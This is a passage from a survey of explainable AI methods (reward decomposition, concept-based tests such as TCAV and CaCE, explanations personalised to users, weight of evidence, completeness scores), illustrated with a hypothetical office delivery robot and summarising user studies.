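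Decomposition can also expose problems in agents that perform well. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained an agent to land safely in *Lunar Lander* and found that shaping rewards determined nearly all its decisions. Designers add these rewards to guide learning, for example by giving points for getting closer to the landing pad. Even near the ground, the reward for avoiding a crash had hardly any influence. In the HRA agent, they noticed large positive values for parts that could only be penalties. They traced this error, which the total value would probably not have revealed, to the software that adjusts the network's weights.

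### Combining goals with the user's concepts

Reward bars can show that the short corridor scored badly on safety, but not what made it seem unsafe. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) added a saliency map for each bar to help explain this. Lee and colleagues instead use concepts, in an architecture that combines reward decomposition with TCAV, which tests whether a push towards a concept would raise or lower a model's output.

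The abstract of their paper does not specify how the two techniques fit together. One natural design is to run the concept test on each part's value separately. The total value is the sum of the parts, so its sensitivity to a concept is the sum of their sensitivities. Suppose a push towards "carpeted floor" changes the values of the short corridor at these rates:

| Part of the value | Sensitivity to "carpeted floor" |
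|---|---|
| Parcel care | +0.5 |
| Energy | −0.4 |
| Time | −0.1 |
| Total | 0 |

A test on the total would show no effect, even though carpet affects three of the robot's goals. With the combined method, the manager could learn that carpet protects the parcel but slows the robot and makes it use more energy. She would supply the concept "carpeted floor", but the designers would still set the goals.

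According to the abstract, Lee and colleagues tested their method in a simulated movement-prediction environment and could "confidently distinguish" between the concepts of agents they had trained with different concepts and priorities. The abstract gives no accuracy figures and mentions no human participants, so its evidence that users can insert their own thinking comes only from agents.

Telling such agents apart is a useful first check, because a method that gave the same explanation for a cautious agent and a hasty one would be worthless. But the test is fairly easy. If researchers train one robot to avoid people and another to hurry, average speed alone may distinguish them, even though it does not explain any particular decision. A harder test would use agents that behave almost identically for different reasons, and would include concepts that affect neither agent's choices. The method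 should then identify each agent's actual reason and give the irrelevant concepts no weight.

Even passing that test would not show that users can explain an arbitrary model's choices by their own priorities. The agents in these experiments were trained with the priorities, so an explanation that mentions them can be true. An agent from elsewhere may have learned from a single total reward. A value of −12 could then mean 12 minutes without a collision, or 2 minutes and half an expected collision at 20 points per collision, and a user couldn't tell which from the number alone. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove that no general method can work out after training which outcome a traditional reinforcement learning agent was aiming for, and that the system has to collect this information during training. A user can still test an existing network for her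 concepts, but she can't change which priorities it was trained with.

### Whether people can identify an agent's priorities

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars with 124 people at Oregon State University who had not studied AI. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it chose one of four areas to attack. Its reward had six parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Participants predicted 14 of its choices. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

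People who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005), but seeing only one kind did not produce a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, reward bars had a clear effect (p = 0.012) and saliency maps had a weaker one (p = 0.086). Of the 46 people who mentioned that the agent was maximising its score, 36 had seen reward bars.

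The explanations helped participants describe the agent's goals but did not show the same benefit for predicting its next move. Prediction accuracy varied widely between situations and did not improve over the session. In three situations, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with no explanation did best, probably because of the amount of information. Participants with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. In another situation, everyone who had only reward bars predicted wrongly. The researchers suspect these participants needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered.

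The bars also revealed a flaw in the agent, which expected large penalties for damaging friendly forts even when it attacked enemies. The researchers had used decomposed SARSA, so the expected penalties reflected the random attacks on friends that the agent made while exploring, although once trained it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected excessive penalties.

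Septon and colleagues asked more directly about priorities. They trained four agents to drive on a simulated highway and three to play *Pacman*, each with different rewards. They analysed answers from 127 people for the highway task and 159 for *Pacman*. For each pair of goals, participants judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Half of them saw reward bars. The researchers also varied whether participants saw random moments or moments when the agent's choice mattered a lot.

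Reward bars improved the answers significantly in both tasks. Showing important moments helped overall only in *Pacman*. The results were less impressive when two priorities were close, as with a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The share of participants who identified its priority correctly was:

| | Random moments | Important moments |
|---|---|---|
| Without reward bars | 18% | 26% |
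| With reward bars | 44% | 55% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right a third of the time. The best group did better than that but was still wrong nearly half the time, and its true accuracy is uncertain (95 percent confidence interval: 41 to 69 percent). For a *Pacman* agent with a slight preference for ghosts over pills, no group was right more than 31 percent of the time. Participants with reward bars did better than those who saw only videos, but did not feel more confident.

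Some features of the study complicate the result. People without reward bars watched short videos, while people with them saw still images, so the groups differed in more than the bars. For *Pacman*, the researchers decided which answers were correct by watching the agents play and inspecting their values. The bars display those same values, so they gave participants some of the information used to decide the correct answers. The highway task avoids this problem because its correct answers followed from the rewards. The agents were also trained with HRA, the method whose values Juozapaitis and colleagues found misleading. On the highway, HRA agents earned about as much reward as agents trained the ordinary way, but this does not show that the value of each part was correct.

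Sukkerd and colleagues avoid the problem of hidden weights by reporting amounts, such as minutes and expected collisions. For each goal, their software looks for the best plan that would do better on that goal than the robot's plan. If there is none, the software reports that the robot's plan is already the best possible for that goal.

These rejected alternatives limit what the robot's priorities could be. Its rejection of the short corridor shows that it equates a collision with more than 12.5 minutes of delay. If it also rejects a detour that takes 4 minutes longer and avoids 0.1 collisions, it must equate a collision with less than 40 minutes. The actual figure is 20 minutes. Such limits may partly explain why participants who saw these contrasts were much better at noticing when a robot's priorities differed from the ones they had to apply. The study supplied 16 different sets of priorities,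 whereas real users would first have to work out how many minutes a collision is worth to them.

### Letting users add a goal of their own

All these explanations use goals that the designers chose. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) describes PRESCA (Preference Specification through Concept Acquisition), which lets a user add a preference in her own terms and then trains the agent to respect it. PRESCA currently handles only preferences for avoiding something. If the concept she wants the agent to avoid isn't already in the system, PRESCA learns it from her.

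In the test case, a version of *Minecraft*, the agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or fetch a broken one from a storage area and repair it. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but she can't read the representation of the game it uses, so she needs another way to explain to it what "in the storage area" means.

Asking her to label random situations would be slow, because the agent is rarely in that area. PRESCA instead uses a causal link between the new concept and one it already knows:

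1. The user explains that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder, a concept the system already recognises.
2. The agent acts at random until it picks up a broken ladder. The situation just before must be an example of "in the storage area".
3. The system takes short random walks from such examples to find similar situations, and samples others at random to find counterexamples. The user labels both kinds.
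4. A classifier learns the concept from her labels.
5. The agent trains with a penalty of 2 points whenever the classifier detects the concept.

If the known concept is further along the causal chain, such as "ladder delivered", the system first learns the concepts in between. To ask fewer questions, it has the user mark the part of an image that shows a concept, then searches for similar images.

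Soni and colleagues set up the rewards, including a 2-point bonus for picking up the broken ladder, so that the agent would normally break the user's rule. An agent trained on these rewards entered the storage area on all ten maps. With PRESCA, the agent delivered the ladder on all ten and never broke the rule. Learning the concept took 303 labels with the direct causal link, 381 labels and 15 marked images with one concept in between, and 382 labels and 30 marked images with two. Without the marked images, the two longer chains took 527 and 689 labels.

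A program simulated the user who gave these labels and answered every question correctly, whereas a real person might tire or make mistakes over 300 questions. The researchers point out that later users can reuse a learned concept, which spreads the effort across users. However, they also inherit the first user's idea of what counts as the storage area.

PRESCA gives users more control than a reweighted explanation does, because the new priority affects the agent's behavior. The user states the preference in words, but the engineers choose the size of the penalty. Here the penalty for one step in the storage area already cancels the bonus, so the rule is close to absolute. A user who wanted the agent to avoid the area unless the detour was very long would need a way to set that trade-off. PRESCA also doesn't explain individual decisions. Its penalty could become a named part of a decomposed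 reward, with a bar for "storage area" beside those for the designers' goals, but Soni and colleagues did not test this.

### Inferring priorities from behaviour

Users often can't see an agent's reward or retrain it, but they can watch what it does. Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, describes a method that builds a graph from recorded behaviour. Each node is a type of situation, and each link has a probability estimated by counting:

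P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

The first factor is how often the agent chooses action a in situation s, and the second is how often that action leads to s′. An analyst then proposes a "desire", meaning an action in a particular kind of situation, such as stopping at a stop sign. The agent's "intention" to fulfil the desire is the probability that it will do so from its current situation, added up over every possible path.

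*Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) applies this method to driving data. In one scene, a car moving fast in a straight line had an intention of 0.993 to keep its lane. In another, a slow car on a lane divider braked, although accelerating and turning right would have been the best way to move into the right lane. The mismatch suggests that another goal had priority, but the intention value alone doesn't identify the agent's priorities.

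One reason is that intention combines what the agent tries to do with what it can do. Suppose the manager thinks the robot likes to leave by the side door. In the east wing, the robot heads for that door 90 percent of the time, but the door is open only half the time. In the west wing, it heads for the door half the time, and the door is open 90 percent of the time. The intention is 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5) in both wings, although the robot tries to use the door much more often in the east.

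Montese therefore adds the "potential intention", the highest value the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil that desire. This is 0.5 in the east wing and 0.9 in the west, so the robot achieves nearly all it could in the east and only half in the west. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) similarly measures how much influence an agent has over an outcome by comparing the best policy for achieving it with the best policy for avoiding it, then places the agent's own policy between them on a scale from 0 to 1. On a linear scale, the robot would score 0.9 in the east wing and 0.5 in the west.

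Montese plans to use such comparisons to find out which goals an agent puts first when its goals conflict. For example, a car might give up a lane change and brake because another vehicle cuts in. Most existing methods assume that an agent pursues one goal at a time, so they can't describe this trade-off. The work is still in progress, and the paper includes no user tests. In principle, a user could propose desires in her own words without access to the model. But the graph can represent only desires that fit its categories of situation, which an analyst chooses.

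Some priorities also can't be determined from behaviour, however long someone watches. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive bounds on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour alone, assuming that it acts on an internal model of the world. For example, if the delivery robot always accepts 5 extra minutes to avoid 0.4 collisions, it may consider a collision as bad as a 20-minute delay or a 30-minute one. In a new building where the safer route takes 10 extra minutes for the same benefit, the break-even point is 25 minutes per collision, so the robot would take the short route if its figure is 20 and the safer route if it is 30.

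## Adjusting an explanation to what the user already knows

A user who can't see an agent's reward or retrain the agent can still ask for an explanation that fits what she knows. *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations* (Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whom a model classifies as at risk of diabetes. Advice to lower his blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre may mean nothing to him, but he understands running 30 minutes longer and losing 2 kilograms. The paper's method changes which explanation the user receives without changing the model.

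### Putting a price on unfamiliar reasons

Many explanation methods search through candidates and keep the one with the lowest penalty, a measure of how poor the explanation is. Jeyasothy and colleagues add a term for incompatibility with the user's knowledge, E. In the version they tested, the software picks the explanation e that minimises

penalty(e) + λ × incompatibility(e, E)

The user sets λ, the weight on incompatibility. The penalty depends on the type of explanation. For a stand-in, which is a simple model that imitates the black box on similar cases, the penalty measures how poorly the model imitates it. For a counterfactual, which is an altered input that would get a different prediction, the penalty measures how much the input was changed.

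Suppose the office manager knows about people and distances but has never thought about glare. Explanation A puts 60 percent of its weight on glare and predicts the wrong route in 5 of 100 similar situations. Explanation B puts 10 percent on glare and the rest mainly on people, and is wrong in 20 of 100. If incompatibility is the share of weight on unfamiliar factors, the costs are:

| λ | A: 0.05 + 0.6λ | B: 0.20 + 0.1λ | Explanation shown |
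|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 | B |

When λ is above 0.3, the manager sees B, which is wrong four times as often. B supports her suspicion about people, and glare almost disappears.

Jeyasothy and colleagues point out that "incompatibility" can also have the opposite meaning. If the aim is to add to the user's knowledge, the software should penalise factors she already knows. The scores are then 0.4 for A and 0.9 for B, so the software chooses A whatever the value of λ. Whether the manager learns about glare depends on which meaning the software's designers choose, and she may never hear about that choice.

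They tested the first meaning with counterfactuals on three datasets. No users took part, so they treated the features in a small decision tree as the user's knowledge. On breast cancer data, a moderate penalty (λ = 6) reduced the average squared change to unfamiliar features from 7.27 to 1.25, while the total squared change rose only from 8.82 to 10.74. Allowing changes only to familiar features raised the total to 22.42, and in 11 percent of cases no such counterfactual existed.

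These counterfactuals require a larger change to the input, but every one of them does change the model's prediction. Adapting a stand-in model to the user's knowledge makes the explanation less accurate. *A General Framework for Personalising Post Hoc Explanations through User Knowledge Integration* (2023), a longer version of the work, covers both types of explanation.

A system that shows B should disclose that it rejected a more accurate explanation. The manager needs to see both error rates and the main factor in the rejected explanation: "This explanation is wrong in 20 of 100 similar situations. One based mostly on glare is wrong in 5." Without the error rates she can't choose λ sensibly, because a weight of 0.3 means nothing by itself. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) warns that disclosing an explanation's limits works only if users can understand and apply the details.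 It also argues that such disclosure doesn't deepen people's understanding of the model and may erode their trust. Naming glare is more useful than a general warning because the manager can cover the glass wall and see what the robot does.

### Letting people mark what is relevant

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses people's judgement to decide which parts of an explanation stand out. Participants decided whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from a text classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right 85 percent of the time. LIME, a standard explanation method, highlighted the ten words it estimated had most influenced each prediction.

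To make the highlights selective, the researchers asked people which words in ten sample reviews were relevant. A small statistical model trained on the answers then predicted which words in a new review people would consider relevant, and the software greyed out the other highlights.

In the first study, 118 people either picked relevant words freely, criticised the AI's highlights, or gave no input and saw ordinary highlights. They then judged 20 reviews, half of which the classifier had got wrong. Selective highlights did not significantly change accuracy or over-reliance, the share of the AI's mistakes that people accepted. People who gave input found the work more demanding, but also found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. Those who picked words freely named only 11 on average, mostly positive ones, and the software greyed out words like "best".

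For the second study, with 161 new people, the researchers used the majority opinion of earlier participants, so nobody had to give input. The results for randomly chosen reviews were:

| | Ordinary highlights | Selective highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| AI mistakes accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |

With the 20 reviews from the first study, there was again no improvement. Lai and colleagues think this fixed set distorted the results, because participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of its reviews. The gain would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the classifier makes fewer mistakes. If people responded to its right and wrong predictions as they did here, their accuracy would rise from about 88 to 91 percent.

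The reason for the improvement is that, when the classifier was wrong, selection raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9 to 43.5 percent. In one review, the highlights marked "this" and "to" as negative. Greying out such words gives people better evidence about the review but a less complete picture of the classifier. Participants felt they understood the AI better even though the display played down the parts of its reasoning that differed most from their own.

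Someone debugging the classifier needs to see the words "this" and "to". For debugging, Lai and colleagues suggest selecting the words that users find surprising. They also prefer greying out the other words to hiding them, so that the information stays on the screen.

### A stand-in built from clinicians' concepts

CLEF (Concept-based Local Explanations with Feedback) builds the user's knowledge into a stand-in model. El Shawi and Al-Mallah used it in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback to Predict All-cause Mortality* to explain a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicts the risk of death for patients who have taken a treadmill stress test.

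To explain its prediction for one patient, CLEF samples 1,000 patients, gives more weight to those who resemble that patient, and gets the forest's prediction for each. It then fits a concept bottleneck to these predictions. The bottleneck uses concepts such as "hypertension", and its decision part is either a small decision tree or a weighted sum.

A clinician starts each concept with one feature from the records. CLEF proposes seven more, one at a time, and the clinician accepts or rejects each. CLEF looks for features that would make the stand-in more faithful to the forest and that resemble those already accepted. A clinician would probably accept "insulin" as a sign of diabetes but reject it as a sign of hypertension, even if linking it to hypertension improved the predictions. The clinician's veto therefore takes priority over fidelity, whereas Jeyasothy and colleagues weigh the user's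 knowledge against fidelity.

The stand-in matched the forest's output in 87 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 77 percent for a version that learned its concepts from labelled patients. It assigned concepts correctly 98 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the other version. However, the user feedback was simulated. The second author listed the features for each concept, and the experiments assumed that a clinician would accept exactly those features. The 98 percent result therefore shows that CLEF can recover a known list, but it is still unknown whether practising clinicians would agree on one. *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020), which introduced this way of proposing features, also relied on simulated feedback.

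The stand-in's prediction differs from the forest's in about one case in eight, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. CLEF's concepts can also overlap. One of its explanations implies that a patient with hypertension, obesity and abnormal blood fats would be at low risk without the abnormal blood fats. But a body mass index above 30 is enough for both obesity and abnormal blood fats to apply, so a patient with such an index can't have one without the other.

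### Familiar words and familiar conclusions

Recent systems also adapt explanations to the reader's background. *ProfileXAI* (2025) adjusts detail and style for machine learning experts, subject specialists and lay users. *Biasing Rule-Based Explanations Towards User Preferences* describes a way to personalise rules to the user's expertise and background knowledge. These systems need information about the user, and an expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* objected that AI doesn't really know a user's level of knowledge.

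Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, went further and based explanations on users' own reasons. They asked ten people how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees distrusted long, detailed reviews, for example, and trusted those that mentioned both strengths and weaknesses. The researchers put these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified a review and then used the cues to write an explanation.

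In a study, 166 participants compared these written explanations with highlighted words from another classifier. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), their average scores were 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.04 for persuasiveness.

These scores measure how plausible the explanations seemed, and the study's design gives little reason to assume they were faithful to the classifier's reasoning. The instructions were meant to mirror users' reasoning instead of the classifier's, and one asked for a "convincing" explanation. ChatGPT had also classified every review in the study correctly, so the results can't show whether people would notice when a convincing explanation supported a wrong answer. Users' cues can also be wrong. One interviewee had believed that fake reviews were long and polished until the correct answers suggested otherwise,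 and an explanation built on that cue could have reinforced the mistake. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose judging explanations by how well they fit both the model's decision procedure and the evidence about the case.

A complete account of a model's decision is usually too long to use, so there is a good case for selecting which reasons to include. But the psychological research that Lai and colleagues cite suggests that people tend to mention what is unusual and leave out common knowledge. For example, someone explaining a motorway accident mentions the sudden lane change, not the normal speed. This supports leaving out what the listener already knows, but not what she would find surprising. If a user is wrong about a model, she most needs to hear the reasons that conflict with her beliefs.

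*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham et al., 2025) proposes selecting information that is new to the user. Its agent keeps a memory of earlier exchanges with a user and estimates which parts of its knowledge are likely to be new to her. Such an agent would tell the office manager about glare because she had never mentioned it. The explanation still needs to use words she understands, but they can describe a reason that is new to her, as in "Bright light from the glass wall makes the robot expect a collision."

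### Evidence for and against the user's own hypothesis

A user can also start with a hypothesis and ask for the evidence for and against it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) proposes this in place of systems that recommend an answer and then justify it. The user's question comes from what she already believes, but the evidence may not support that belief.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, measure the evidence that a feature x provides for a hypothesis h as

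woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

This "weight of evidence" is positive if the feature is more common when the hypothesis is true. Suppose irregular streaks appear in 60 percent of melanomas and 15 percent of other skin lesions. Their weight for melanoma is log 4, or about 1.39. If regular pigmentation appears in 20 percent of melanomas and 40 percent of other lesions, its weight is log 0.5, or −0.69. If the two signs are independent given the diagnosis, the weights for a lesion with both add up to 0.69, which doubles the odds of melanoma.

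Le and colleagues suggest that users could also multiply each weight by an importance they choose, so a doctor could give dense hair in the picture an importance of zero. The new total would then reflect the doctor's judgement instead of the model's calculation, as with goals re-weighted only in a report.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), by the same team, applies the idea to concepts. A user uploads a picture of a skin lesion, selects one of seven diagnoses, and sees which concepts count for and against it. The researchers replaced the last layer of a concept-based classifier with the weight-of-evidence calculation, so the evidence describes the rebuilt model. With named concepts, its F1 scores were 73 to 79 percent, against 77 to 80 for the original networks. The named concepts rely on vectors for signs such as irregular streaks, and Nicolson and colleagues found that such vectors could be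 too poor to interpret. The team left evaluation by medical experts to future work.

In *Towards the New XAI*, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was wrong about half of them. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw the same evidence without the recommendation, and a third could see the evidence for all three prices but no recommendation.

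| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence only | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |

Hiding the recommendation made people agree with the model less, whether it was right or wrong. But people who saw the evidence for every price were better at telling when it was right. Their agreement was 22 percentage points higher when the model was right than when it was wrong, compared with 8 points for those who saw a recommendation. The Brier score, which measures the error in people's stated probabilities, improved only slightly.

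If a model misjudges the evidence, showing people the evidence for and against each answer can't correct the error. One house had a high price, but all the evidence favoured "medium" and there was strong evidence against "high". In a follow-up study that asked people for their reasons, everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium".

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no benefit from letting people click to see evidence for and against. In the study, 375 people estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Those given this option had an average Brier score of 0.230, compared with 0.200 for those without AI help and 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). The model was only slightly better than unaided participants, which left little room for improvement.

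Kornowicz also showed evidence only when people asked for it, whereas the house-price study showed some from the start. Of the 91 people in Kornowicz's study who could ask for evidence, only 57 did so in every round. A user who feels sure of her hypothesis has little reason to open the evidence against it, so designers who want her to consider that evidence should probably show it by default.

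## Checking that the explanation describes the model

Evidence against a user's hypothesis helps her only if it accurately describes the model. Researchers have four main ways to check this, listed from weakest to strongest. In the example, an explanation attributes the delivery robot's detour to people in the short corridor.

| Test | The explanation passes if | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
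| Reading | A classifier can tell from the network's activations whether people are present | The network may not use this information |
| Removal | Erasing "people" from the activations changes the robot's output | The erased direction may also carry glare |
| Editing | Taking the people out of the camera image changes the output as the explanation implies | The result may hold only for the edited images |
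| Prediction | The explanation helps an observer predict the robot's choices in new situations | It may rely on something that merely accompanies the real cause |

Reading a concept from a network's activations with a classifier is weak evidence that the model uses that concept, because networks carry information that never affects the output. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) cites simple constructed examples which show that such classifiers can't reliably explain what causes a model's behaviour.

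For removal, an analyst subtracts the part of the activations a that lies along the concept vector v:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

With the manager's vector for people, v = (0.6, 0.8), and activations a = (2, 1), the projection a · v is 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component in the "people" direction. The analyst then runs the rest of the network on these values and compares the outputs. The concept may still be detectable from other directions, so iterative nullspace projection fits a new classifier after each removal and removes the direction it finds. Removal can also produce activations unlike any that a real image would cause, so it helps to check that erasing a random direction of the same size has less effect.

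Editing the input avoids both problems and needs no access to the network, so it works on closed models. Prediction tests more of the model's behavior, but it is the strongest test only if the new cases separate features that usually appear together. For example, one image of a glass-walled corridor with a different carpet would reveal the blue-carpet rule.

### The effect of a single concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of a concept C on a model's output f as

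CaCE = E[f | do(C = 1)] − E[f | do(C = 0)]

do(C = 1) means making the concept present and changing nothing else. This differs from collecting inputs that already contain the concept, because those inputs may have other things in common.

Suppose the manager has 100 pictures of corridors with people and 100 without. The output is the robot's probability of taking the long route:

| | Glare | No glare |
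|---|---|---|
| People | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| No people | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Glare appears in 75 of the pictures with people but in only 25 of those without. The average output is therefore 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.675 with people and 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.275 without, a difference of 0.40. But if she edits the people out of a picture without changing the light, the output falls by only 0.25. The remaining 0.15 is due to glare, which raises the output by 0.30 and is 50 percentage points more common in pictures with people. Attributing the full 0.40 to people overstates their effect by 60 percent.

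Goyal and colleagues measured such errors using networks that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. The bars were red or green, and the researchers varied how strongly colour was correlated with orientation. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true effect of colour on each network.

| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect | Plain difference | Effect estimated from generated pairs | TCAV score |
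|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

The plain difference was too large every time. A TCAV score is a share of pictures, so it need not equal the effect, but a score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that had no effect. The concept vector for a colour probably also pointed partly towards the orientation that usually appeared with it.

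When nobody can redraw a picture to change the concept, a network can generate the pair instead. Goyal and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates pictures from a compact code, and used it to generate two pictures from the same code, switching only the concept. This worked well for the bars, but a variant that starts from a real picture did worse, estimating an effect of 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. The generator also learns from the same lopsided data as the classifier. If most pictures of people contain glare, it may add glare whenever it adds a person, and the estimate will then include the effects of both.

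### Letting people make the edits

For text, people can make the edits themselves. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked online workers to rewrite them so that only one aspect changed. For example, a worker might turn a rude waiter into a friendly one and leave the description of the food as it was. The resulting collection has 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambience and noise. Five other workers checked each text, and 99 percent of the edits changed the aspect as intended.

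When two versions of a review differ in one aspect, the difference between the model's outputs is the effect of that aspect in that case. Abraham and colleagues scored each explanation method by how far its predicted effects were from the actual effects. They tested six methods, including TCAV, on a language model they had trained to predict star ratings.

A simple baseline did best overall. It finds another review with the same aspects as the edited version and uses the model's output for that one. Iterative nullspace projection matched it on the direction of the effects, but no method did better on both direction and size. The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV, which received no information about whether an aspect was changing for the better or the worse. Still, a user could apply the baseline without special software by finding a similar case that differs in the concept she cares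 about and seeing what the model does with it.

An explanation of a model should be based on how the model behaves, which can differ from what is true of the world. Changing the service from bad to good raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average but the model's predictions by 1.42. For food, the two figures were almost the same, at 1.84 and 1.90. An explanation based on how much service matters to diners would sound right but understate how much service affects the model's predictions.

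### When one concept causes another

Sometimes the right comparison lets other conditions change too. Suppose motion sensors switch on bright lights when someone enters the short corridor, and this is the only reason people and glare are associated. If nobody had been there, the lights would more often have been off. The full effect of people is then 0.40, of which 0.25 is direct and 0.15 comes through the lights. The manager would need the full effect to decide whether to keep people out of the corridor, and the direct effect to decide whether to retrain the robot's response to people.

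Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, add this kind of knowledge to the explanation. Their framework has three parts: the black box, a generator that turns a list of concepts into an input, and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. Its main measure is the probability of sufficiency:

PS = P(output would be B if C were present | C is absent and the output is A)

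This is the chance that adding the concept would have changed the model's decision. The formula works the same way for removing a concept.

The researchers tried the method on two classifiers for celebrity photographs, one for whether a person looks young and one for whether they look attractive. Grey hair would have changed "young" to "old" in 32 percent of cases, and glasses in 0.2 percent. For grey hair, the figure was 58 percent for men and 18 percent for women, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

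The causal model changed the results when concepts depended on each other. For young women without make-up whom the classifier rated unattractive, adding make-up changed the rating in 41 percent of cases when the causal model let make-up also affect the appearance of the nose and eyebrows. The figure was 35 percent when the researchers treated the concepts as independent.

Bjøru and colleagues also compared the measure with TCAV. For women rated unattractive, the TCAV score for arched eyebrows was 0.995, meaning that a small push towards arched eyebrows would have raised the attractiveness score in almost every picture. Yet adding them changed the rating in only 3 percent of cases, while removing them changed it in 9 percent. Part of the gap may arise because a small push can raise the score without changing the rating, but that can't explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the rating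 more often than adding them. The researchers suggest that other concepts associated with arched eyebrows influenced the TCAV result.

These numbers depend on assumptions that a user would have trouble checking. A language model helped decide which concepts cause which. The generator also made poorer pictures of people with grey hair, which may have affected the result for that concept. The framework can often give only a range from data and a causal diagram alone, such as 40 to 44 percent for make-up. But it makes its assumptions explicit, so a user who disagrees with one can ask for a new calculation.

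### How much the named concepts leave out

A concept can have a real effect on the output and still be a small part of the story. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, measure how much a whole set of concepts accounts for. They keep only the concept scores, train a small network to turn these back into activations, and run the rest of the original model on the result. The completeness score is

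completeness = (accuracy from concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose the robot's network identifies blocked corridors correctly 90 percent of the time, and random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. If predictions based only on the manager's concepts are correct 70 percent of the time, the concepts' completeness is (0.70 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.5.

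The named concepts can score low even when they are important. For example, the robot might take the long route when either people or glare is present, but not both. If each is present half the time, independently of the other, someone who knows only whether people are present can do no better than guess. The completeness of "people" is then 0, even though every decision depends on whether people are present. Adding "glare" raises it to 1.

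Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts using Shapley values, which average what each concept adds over every order in which the concepts could join the set. If "people" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "glare" alone has 0.3 and both together have 0.9, then "people" adds 0.5 when it joins first and 0.6 when it joins second, so its share is 0.55. The share for "glare" is 0.35, and the two shares add up to 0.9.

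In a test with film reviews, four concepts found by an algorithm reached a completeness of 0.97 for a classifier with 90 percent accuracy. Yeh and colleagues also added five short passages typical of one concept, with words such as "worst" and "awful", to the end of each review. The average score, where higher means more positive, fell from 0.52 to 0.10.

Kůr and colleagues prove that a set of concepts cannot be very incomplete if it reproduces the activations well. Let L be the most that the output can change per unit of change in the activations. Then

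completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the original activations and the ones rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the resulting difference in the output, and the completeness error is the difference that would remain with the best possible use of the concepts. If L is 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.05, the output is typically off by no more than 0.1. An analyst gets this guarantee without having to search for the best way to use the concepts.

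High completeness shows that the concepts contain enough information to recover the model's output, but not that the model uses the concepts the user named. If blue carpet always accompanies glare, a list with "blue carpet" in place of "glare" could score just as well. Concept scores can also contain information beyond the named concept, as leakage in concept bottleneck models shows. Completeness is therefore most useful as a warning, because a low score means the model relies on something the user has not named, although the score does not identify it.

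### Finding concepts nobody named

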